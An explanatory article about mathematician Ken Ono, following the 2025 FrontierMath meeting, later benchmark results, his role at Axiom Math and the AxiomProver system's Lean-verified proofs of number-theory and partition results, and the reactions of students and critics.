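To finish the fourth tier, Epoch AI brought about 30 mathematicians to Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. Ono was responsible for number theory as one of five judges at Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*. Epoch AI asked participants to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research, and then make it harder for AI with help from colleagues in nearby fields. The judges looked for original, deep problems that they expected AI to take longest to solve.

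The best-known account of the weekend is Scientific American's June 2025 article *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. On Saturday night, Ono gave o4-mini what he called "a good Ph.D.-level problem" in number theory. The model spent two minutes reviewing the literature, tried a simpler version of the problem, and produced a correct solution within about ten minutes. It added that it needed no citation because it had computed "the mystery number" itself. Ono found this cheeky but was also shaken. "That's what a scientist does," he told the magazine. "That's frightening."

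This story is about one problem. The article calls it an open question, but participants were supposed to write problems they could solve, so presumably "open" meant only that nobody had published the answer. The model's remark suggests the answer was a number, and finding the right number is easier than proving it is right.

Ono later described o4-mini in more measured terms. He told *Physics Today* that it might not get the right answer to a research-level problem, "but it said the right things and it knew the right papers". He said it would take at least three or four months to reach that level of conversation with a beginning graduate student. According to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, he also acknowledged that its answers might be convincing but wrong. The title comes from Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, who told *Scientific American* that o4-mini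 had mastered "proof by intimidation" because it sounded so sure of everything.

Some coverage overstated the evidence. *Scientific American*'s article also ran in *Live Science* as *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, although the text reports that the group found ten questions o4-mini could not answer. *Scientific American*'s page carries no correction, but it now says the model could answer some of "the field's hardest solvable problems", which is milder than "the world's" in the *Live Science* version.

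The measured results look very different from Ono's impression. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025 o4-mini had the best score of any model on Tier 4, at only 6.3 per cent. This does not quite refute Ono, because Epoch AI had paid people to find problems that o4-mini would fail, which made a low score more likely. The 20 per cent on the easier tiers is probably a fairer figure. Ono's view is only an impression, but it is still useful because he knew the papers the model was drawing on and could tell whether its output made sense.

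### FrontierMath since then

Models have since solved nearly all of Tier 4. The later scores below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which collects Epoch AI's data.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Wolf |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Epoch AI |
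| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | LLM Reference |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | LLM Reference |

The last two scores are for a corrected version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and dropped seven from Tier 4, which left 43. GPT-5 Pro scored 19.5 per cent on the corrected set, compared with 13 per cent on the original, so the corrections explain only a small part of the overall rise in scores.

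All five models in the table are OpenAI's, and the company had seen 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, which is another reason for suspicion. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems that OpenAI had not seen and 25 per cent of those it had, the reverse of what cheating would produce. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 per cent in September 2026.

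In Berkeley, the mathematicians had talked about a "tier five" of questions that even the best of them could not solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced something close to this, a set of 68 statements from open problems associated with Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each statement in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the statements as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

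### Good questions and hallucinations

Epoch AI filmed its interview with Ono during the Berkeley meeting. He mentioned what he had learned "after just 5 or 6 hours", which suggests that they filmed it on the afternoon of Saturday 17 May, before o4-mini solved his problem that night. His comments therefore date from before his low spirits that summer and well before he joined Axiom.

He said it was very hard to predict which problems AI would find difficult. Glazer had surveyed the participants that day, and they were not very good at predicting this. The weaknesses Ono could name were in what he called "the creative bits". He defended hallucination, in which a model confidently makes things up, because mathematicians also make guesses that go beyond the literature. Nine out of ten of these guesses may be silly. The skill is knowing which to drop and which to pursue, and he thought AI was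 not always good at that.

Ono also did not think AI could ask good questions. In his view, a mathematician starts with a problem that is far too hard and looks for smaller questions that might shed light on it, perhaps 30 of them over 20 or 30 years. These go beyond the follow-ups that chatbots suggest at the end of an answer. He said mathematicians would never be obsolete because AI could not ask such questions, though he added that it would be "a profound moment" if it ever did.

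FrontierMath cannot settle whether AI can ask good questions, because people write or choose all its problems. Ono's own example is more awkward for him, because by his account a computer suggested that partitions could detect primes. Proposing a pattern that turns out to be worth proving is at least close to asking a good question.

His forecasts were too cautious. He hoped that models would score zero on the new problems "for quite some time", though he doubted that this would last until 2030. In July 2025 most leading models scored zero, as Wolf reported, but o4-mini did not, and by September 2026 GPT-6.1 Sol had a perfect score. He also hoped that AI might reveal a pattern to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, or at least something close enough to give its main consequences. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the full hypothesis in November 2026, eighteen months after the interview.

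### A change of mind

Ono told *Physics Today* that he was depressed in June and July 2025. The model had been trained on all his papers, and he expected his next paper to depend largely on what he had thought about for the last 30 years. He wondered what was left for him to do if a few keystrokes could draw on all that thinking. He did not object to companies training models on his papers, which he posts online for anyone to read. He feels differently about his commercial books, one of which is covered by Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

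He took some comfort in the "last 3–5%" of the work on a theorem, when a mathematician has to find an elegant new argument or do a difficult calculation that a model cannot look up. But he worried that his career had been reduced to finding problems where he could supply that last part.

Ono had first seen the human share of the work as a small part at the end of a proof. He cheered up when he measured it by mental effort and saw it as most of the thinking. He reckoned that working out the solution takes about 90 per cent of a mathematician's mental effort but fills perhaps a third of the paper. The rest mostly sets out what people already know. AI could do much of that, and it could also write lemmas (small results used to prove a bigger one) and catch missing references. It would make mistakes, but he could check its work.

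One example of how he wants to use the time comes from a night when he could not sleep and asked a chatbot who at Stanford worked on both mathematics and neuroscience. An hour later he was reading about brain cells that help people navigate and that form a hexagonal lattice, a kind of structure he had long studied as a number theorist. He has since moved on to neuroscience textbooks. He is much less keen on scientists using AI to publish three times as many papers.

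Part of this reasoning quickly became outdated. In 2025 it was reasonable to hope that AI would do the routine work and leave the new arguments to people, but by late 2026 AI was finding new arguments too, some of them in number theory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240. That leaves people little of the "last 3–5%". Ono's case for using AI to explore unfamiliar fields and his claim about good questions do not depend on people keeping that share.

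### Joining Carina Hong's company

Ono had other reasons to consider a move. He asked himself whether he would serve science better by writing 20 more papers for specialists or by taking part in what was happening in AI. *SwimSwam* reports that he also feared cuts to federal research funding. He had several offers from Silicon Valley, and in December 2025 he chose Axiom Math in Palo Alto. Its founder, Carina Hong, had done research in his summer programme as an undergraduate.

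Hong started the company in March 2025, two months before the Berkeley meeting. According to Khanh Linh in *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* (2026), it aims to build an "AI mathematician" that can reason through known results, come up with new conjectures and verify them with formal proofs. The formal proofs directly address "proof by intimidation", because sounding confident does not help a model that has to write its argument in Lean. The goal of producing conjectures is more surprising, since seven months earlier Ono had said that AI could not ask good questions.

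Investors had put $64 million into the company by the time Ono joined, and in early 2026 they valued it at $1.6 billion. They hope its technology will have uses beyond mathematics. AI now writes code faster than people can debug it, so a tool that can prove a program correct could be worth a lot of money. *SwimSwam* also mentions possible uses in financial engineering and algorithmic trading.

Ono took leave from UVA but did not leave academia. Some coverage suggested that he had. *SwimSwam*, for example, wrote that he was "leaving his tenured position", although its headline correctly said he was taking leave. "This isn't a goodbye to UVA," he wrote on Facebook. He gave up classroom teaching but planned to keep supervising research and students there remotely, and to continue working with the swimming team's data analyst. When people called the move a loss to academic mathematics, he replied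 on LinkedIn that he expected to spend "even more time doing mathematics".

His salary at Axiom is similar to what he earned at Virginia, and he also has shares in the company. *Physics Today* first reported him as saying that he had no equity, but corrected the article on 1 May 2026, two days after publication, when he clarified that he did. The article does not give the size of his stake.

Ono's job at Axiom Math is a good reason to be careful with what he has said about AI since December 2025, especially about tools for checking proofs, because he stands to gain if people believe him. The job cannot explain his reaction in Berkeley, which *Scientific American* printed six months before he joined. However, he was already a consultant for Epoch AI, and FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI, whose model had impressed him so much.

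## Work at Axiom Math and the response to it

As founding mathematician at Axiom, Ono explains to the engineers how mathematicians work and thinks about which of their habits a program could copy. He does not write code. He told Physics Today in April 2026 that he had written three internal papers for the engineers the week before. Outsiders cannot judge how much such papers have shaped the software, but his part in the company's published research is easier to trace because he is named as an author.

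In the same interview, he described three uses of AI in science. He called chatbots "the most awesome librarians", good at finding what people already know, but said he would not want a librarian to be his neurosurgeon. He compared programs that check proofs to a mathematics teacher, and thought they could help physicists check the mathematics behind their work on black holes. The third use is machine learning, which can find patterns that people cannot see, and this is perhaps where he thinks AI has done most for science so far. His example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In March 2026, Axiom released its own pattern-finding tool, Axplorer, for scientists who suspect that a mathematical dataset contains a hidden pattern but do not know how to look for it.

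Most of Axiom's published work is about proofs, and comes from a system called AxiomProver.

### How AxiomProver works

AxiomProver takes a statement in ordinary language and tries to produce a proof that a computer can check. A good example is *Parity of k-Differentials in Genus Zero and One* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which lists Ono as one of its five authors. The work began at a conference, where the geometer Dawei Chen told Ono about a conjecture. Chen and Quentin Gendron had reduced a question about the geometry of surfaces to a counting problem that they couldn't solve.

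The problem starts with an odd number k ≥ 3 and a whole number n, where neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers b₁ and b₂ meet these conditions:

- both lie between 1 and (k − 1)/2
- their sum is at least (k + 1)/2
- b₂ and n × b₁ leave the same remainder on division by k

The conjecture was that the number of pairs is odd exactly when (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is odd. For k = 5 and n = 1, the only pair is (2, 2), and 6/4 rounds down to 1. For k = 7 and n = 1, the two pairs are (2, 2) and (3, 3), and 8/4 is 2.

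The company gave AxiomProver the conjecture with no hints and none of the geometry. It found the step that Chen and Gendron had missed, which was to restate the problem using Jacobi symbols, a standard number theory tool whose values here are 1 and −1. That left one identity to prove: the number of pairs equals F(n + 1) − F(n), where F(a) is a certain sum of fractions, each rounded down.

The identity then went through the system's usual steps:

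1. People write the statement in ordinary language and specify a version of Lean.
2. AxiomProver translates the statement into Lean and saves it in a file called problem.lean.
3. It searches for a proof and saves it as solution.lean.
4. A separate program checks that the proof is complete and that it proves the statement in problem.lean, rather than a slightly different one.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry", so the check also looks for that word and for any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A proof that passes is about as certain as any in mathematics, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

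However, the check only shows that the Lean statement is true, and the translation into Lean may be wrong. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another drops the remainder, so 7/2 is 3. Subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The first convention suits the identity, because F rounds its fractions down. The second could have changed the identity's meaning, so the Lean version switches to integers, which can be negative. Chen and his co-authors printed the Lean statement and explained it so that readers could compare it with the original.

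They also made clear that Lean had checked little of the paper. AxiomProver formalized the identity, but not the geometry or the argument that leads from the identity to the conjecture. That argument uses two classical theorems that would have taken extra work to put into Lean. People have to check the geometry and the argument by reading ordinary proofs.

### Primes and the tau function

AxiomProver worked with the least help on *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026). Ono is one of the paper's 21 authors and one of five credited as mathematical contributors. The subject goes back to the nineteenth century, when Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for prime exponents that are "regular". The definition uses Bernoulli numbers, which are fractions that appear in formulas for sums of powers. A prime p is regular if it divides none of the numerators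 of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄ and so on up to index p − 3. For example, 691 is not regular because B₁₂ is −691/2730.

The new theorem says that almost every prime p passes Kummer's test at least for indices up to √p/(log p)^α, where α is any fixed number above 1/2. The proof is a counting argument, given here without its constants:

- Multiply together the numerators of the first m Bernoulli numbers with even index. Any prime that fails the test within that range must divide the product.
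- The logarithm of the product is at most about m² log m, and a number of that size has at most about m² different prime factors.
- To cover all primes up to X, take m = √X/(log X)^α. At most about X/(log X)^(2α) of them can fail.
- There are about X/log X primes up to X. Because 2α is more than 1, the share that fails shrinks to zero.

People gave AxiomProver only the statement of the theorem, and it returned about 3,500 lines of Lean. More than 1,000 of those lines re-prove part of a classical theorem that the paper only cites. The authors believe the result is new but describe the methods as standard for specialists. They then wrote the paper without AI and worked out what the theorem implies for deeper parts of number theory.

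People did more of the planning for *ABC Implies That Ramanujan's Tau Function Misses Almost All Primes* (Angdinata, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Ono also signed as a mathematical contributor. Ramanujan's tau function τ(n) gives the coefficients of the 24th power of Dedekind's eta function. The paper is about which primes appear among the function's values, ignoring signs. These primes are hard to find, and one known example, τ(251²), has 26 digits.

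The theorem says that at most about X^(13/22) of the primes up to X appear, a vanishing share. It assumes the abc conjecture, which says roughly that if a + b = c and the three numbers have no common factor, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide them. The connection comes from a formula for τ(p²), where p is a prime. If τ(p²) is a prime ℓ or its negative, then

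τ(p)² − p¹¹ = ±ℓ

When ℓ is small compared with p¹¹, a square must lie unusually close to an eleventh power, which the abc conjecture implies is rare.

AxiomProver received the theorem, two lemmas that break its proof into parts, and the source files of three earlier papers. It could also assume the abc conjecture and a result by the mathematician B. Xiong. It proved and formalized the lemmas and the theorem, but the lemmas had already given it the outline of a proof. Xiong read the first draft and made an important improvement by pointing out how to lower the exponent from about 9/10 to 13/22.

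### Ten conjectures about partitions

*Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* (Chen, Ono and Zhang, 2026) is the clearest record of what AxiomProver could and could not do in spring 2026, because it reports the failures too. Cristina Ballantine and three colleagues posted ten conjectures on 11 May 2026, and the paper, dated 19 May, settles six of them.

Each partition gets a polynomial, with one factor 1 + xⁱ for every part i. The partition 3 + 1 gives (1 + x³)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x³ + x⁴, whose exponents 0, 1, 3 and 4 are the totals that can be made from its parts. The next step is to add up the reciprocals of these polynomials for all partitions of n, and write the result as one fraction. For n = 2, this gives

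1/(1 + x²) + 1/(1 + x)² = (2 + 2x + 2x²) / [(1 + x²)(1 + x)²]

The conjectures concern the numerators and denominators of such fractions after any factor that all the terms share is removed. Some cover all partitions, and others only those whose parts are odd, powers of 2 or powers of 3.

For each conjecture, the company gave AxiomProver the text and a one-line instruction to formalize it. Nobody wrote or repaired any of the Lean by hand. The system proved Conjectures 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Ballantine and her colleagues had already noted that 5 and 7 are equivalent, so these are five separate results. The formula printed for Conjecture 10 is false if read literally, and the paper proves the version that its authors think was meant.

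Conjecture 8 is that, for partitions into odd parts, setting x = −1 in the numerator gives the largest odd divisor of n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This is easy to check for n = 3, where the partitions are 3 and 1 + 1 + 1 and the numerator is (1 + x)² + (1 − x + x²). At x = −1 the numerator equals 3, which is the largest odd divisor of 3! = 6.

Conjecture 2 is that for all partitions of n, the fraction is in lowest terms. The denominator is zero only at certain points on the unit circle in the complex plane, so it is enough to show that the numerator is never zero there. Most of the numerator's terms are zero at such a point. The rest correspond to the partitions of a smaller number r. If these terms are drawn as arrows from zero, they all point the same way, so they cannot cancel.

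This is because the direction of each arrow depends only on the sum of the parts. For example, when r = 2 and x = e^(πi/3), the arrow for 1 + x points 30° above the horizontal, and the arrow for 1 + x² points 60° above it. The polynomial for the partition 2 therefore points at 60°, and the polynomial for 1 + 1 points at 30° + 30° = 60°.

Readers can follow this neat argument without Lean. The paper credits Ballantine and her colleagues with the reduction to r and presents the idea about directions as new, but does not make clear whether that idea came from AxiomProver or the people who wrote the paper. They say only that the Lean proofs do not look like the written ones, and that turning one into the other requires reconstructing the ideas behind the code.

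AxiomProver failed to prove these four:

- Conjecture 1: the numerator never factors into polynomials of lower degree.
- Conjecture 3: the coefficients of the numerator's even powers rise to a peak and then fall.
- Conjecture 4: the denominator is "log-concave", meaning that the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours, except when n is 3, 5, 6 or 7.
- Conjecture 6: the numerator is log-concave for partitions into powers of 2.

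It did find that Conjecture 6 was false as printed. For n = 4, the coefficients are 4, 10, 18, 18, 20, 18, 18, 10 and 4, and 18² = 324 is less than 18 × 20 = 360. Ballantine and her colleagues replied that they had meant to exclude n = 4 and n = 5. The paper leaves the corrected conjecture and the other three open.

Most of the conjectures that AxiomProver proved concern the numerator at special points where nearly all the terms disappear. The open ones concern every coefficient at once, or every possible factor, and have no such shortcut. Mathematicians would probably have found the open ones harder too. The conjectures were only eight days old, so few people can have tried them, and six proofs in that time are better evidence of speed than of depth.

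By September, Ono was using the system more as a collaborator. *Rogers–Ramanujan Identities from the Geometry of X^a = Y^b* (Huang, Lau and Ono, 2026) extended a famous pair of partition identities. The first equates the number of partitions of n whose parts all differ by at least 2 with the number whose parts all leave remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 5. For n = 6, the first group is 6, 5 + 1 and 4 + 2, and the second is 6, 4 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

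Yifeng Huang and two other colleagues had conjectured an identity for every pair of whole numbers 1 < a < b with no common factor. The identity above is the case a = 2, b = 3. Earlier papers had dealt with a = 3, and nothing was known beyond that. The new paper proves all the remaining cases. People and AxiomProver searched the literature, ran numerical experiments, and tried and rejected many strategies, and the authors chose the direction throughout. This time a person also wrote the Lean statement, which lowers the risk of a bad translation. The result is more substantial than the six conjectures, but it is harder to say how much AxiomProver contributed.

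### Larger projects and stronger rivals

By late May 2026, five journals had accepted human-written papers based on AxiomProver's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*. Ono said that in some cases the system had gone from an open research problem to a complete proof in about 24 hours.

The company's biggest projects since then have put known mathematics into Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the largest of these, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, on 26 October. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents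 for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also report, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, that they found a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps, and got around it by another route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The discovery is a strong case for formalization, since the classification is among the best-known theorems in algebra. Ono is listed among the project's mathematical contributors but is not one of its four core contributors, and the list does not describe his contribution.

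On 4 November Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which turns a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean code that other formal proofs can reuse. The company has also formalized work on bounded gaps between primes.

None of this drew as much attention as the general-purpose models. In May an OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Ono told Axios that Axiom's work was "complementary, but different", because it paired a readable paper with a machine-checkable proof. In September OpenAI's models solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the company published hundreds more results that autumn. Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed.

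This narrows the difference Ono described. Machine-checked proofs no longer set Axiom apart, though readable papers and reusable libraries still might. His comparison of chatbots to librarians is also out of date, because the Riemann hypothesis can't be proved by looking things up.

### Students and critics

On 10 September 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the audience as angry. "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist," Ono told them, adding that they needed to brace. He could not get through a slide without more questions. One student was not sure what the takeaway was. When Ono said that mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid a bleak future, another student, hands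 trembling, asked what his "very best" was. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, wanted to know how Ono replied, because the article does not report an answer.

The question was fair, because Ono was warning students about a change that his own company, in which he owns shares, is trying to speed up. But the warning was reasonable, and many established mathematicians were just as shaken. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field.

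Telling people to "brace" gives them nothing to do. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects to the habit of asking what will happen to mathematics because it turns mathematicians into spectators. He would rather they decided what they want to happen.

Ono had answered some of these worries more fully in his Physics Today interview in April. He rejected the idea that manual trades such as plumbing are the only safe choice, which he called giving up on young people. He said that science, law and policy would still need people to make judgments and take responsibility for them. He also argued that courses built around grades and certificates make little sense now that knowledge is easy to get, and he called on university presidents and provosts to redesign the curriculum around "what is truly human". They could at least act on this, but he did not say what such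 a curriculum would contain, and the proposal does not help a doctoral student who is about to look for work.

Ono agreed that AI can erode skills, and said the loss is huge if a scientist asks a question, takes the answer and stops there. He hopes AI will lead people to deeper questions and unfamiliar fields, but the tools do not push anyone towards them, and a young mathematician under pressure to publish has good reason to take the answer and move on.

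A June 2026 essay in Boston Review makes a broader case against companies that mechanize mathematics. It names Axiom as one of them but does not mention Ono. Its author, a number theorist, argues that mathematicians want understanding, while a proof checker can only confirm that a proof is correct. He quotes Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof "makes us wiser". He writes that many mathematicians' nightmare is a million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The actual proof, which came five months later, had 17 million lines.

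Axiom partly concedes the point in its papers, which say that a Lean file is written for a machine and that people have to extract the ideas from it. The argument about arrows shows that a short paper can explain why a theorem is true even when the machine-checked version does not. It is much harder to see how anyone could explain 43.1 million lines this way, although in that case long human proofs already existed.

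The essay also objects to the business itself, describing mathematics as a gift economy with no trade secrets and complaining that AI companies hide how much human help their systems had. Axiom is more open than most, because it publishes its Lean files and its papers list what AxiomProver received, though they do not explain how the company trained it. The essay's author also helped write the Leiden Declaration, a code of ethics for AI and mathematics that covers authors' rights, among other things. On those rights, Ono asks only for payment for his commercial books.

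Ono does not seem to have commented publicly on the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October he published a new criterion for the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a much larger family of functions. By 4 December, Braverman was also listing proofs of the generalized hypothesis among AI's recent results.
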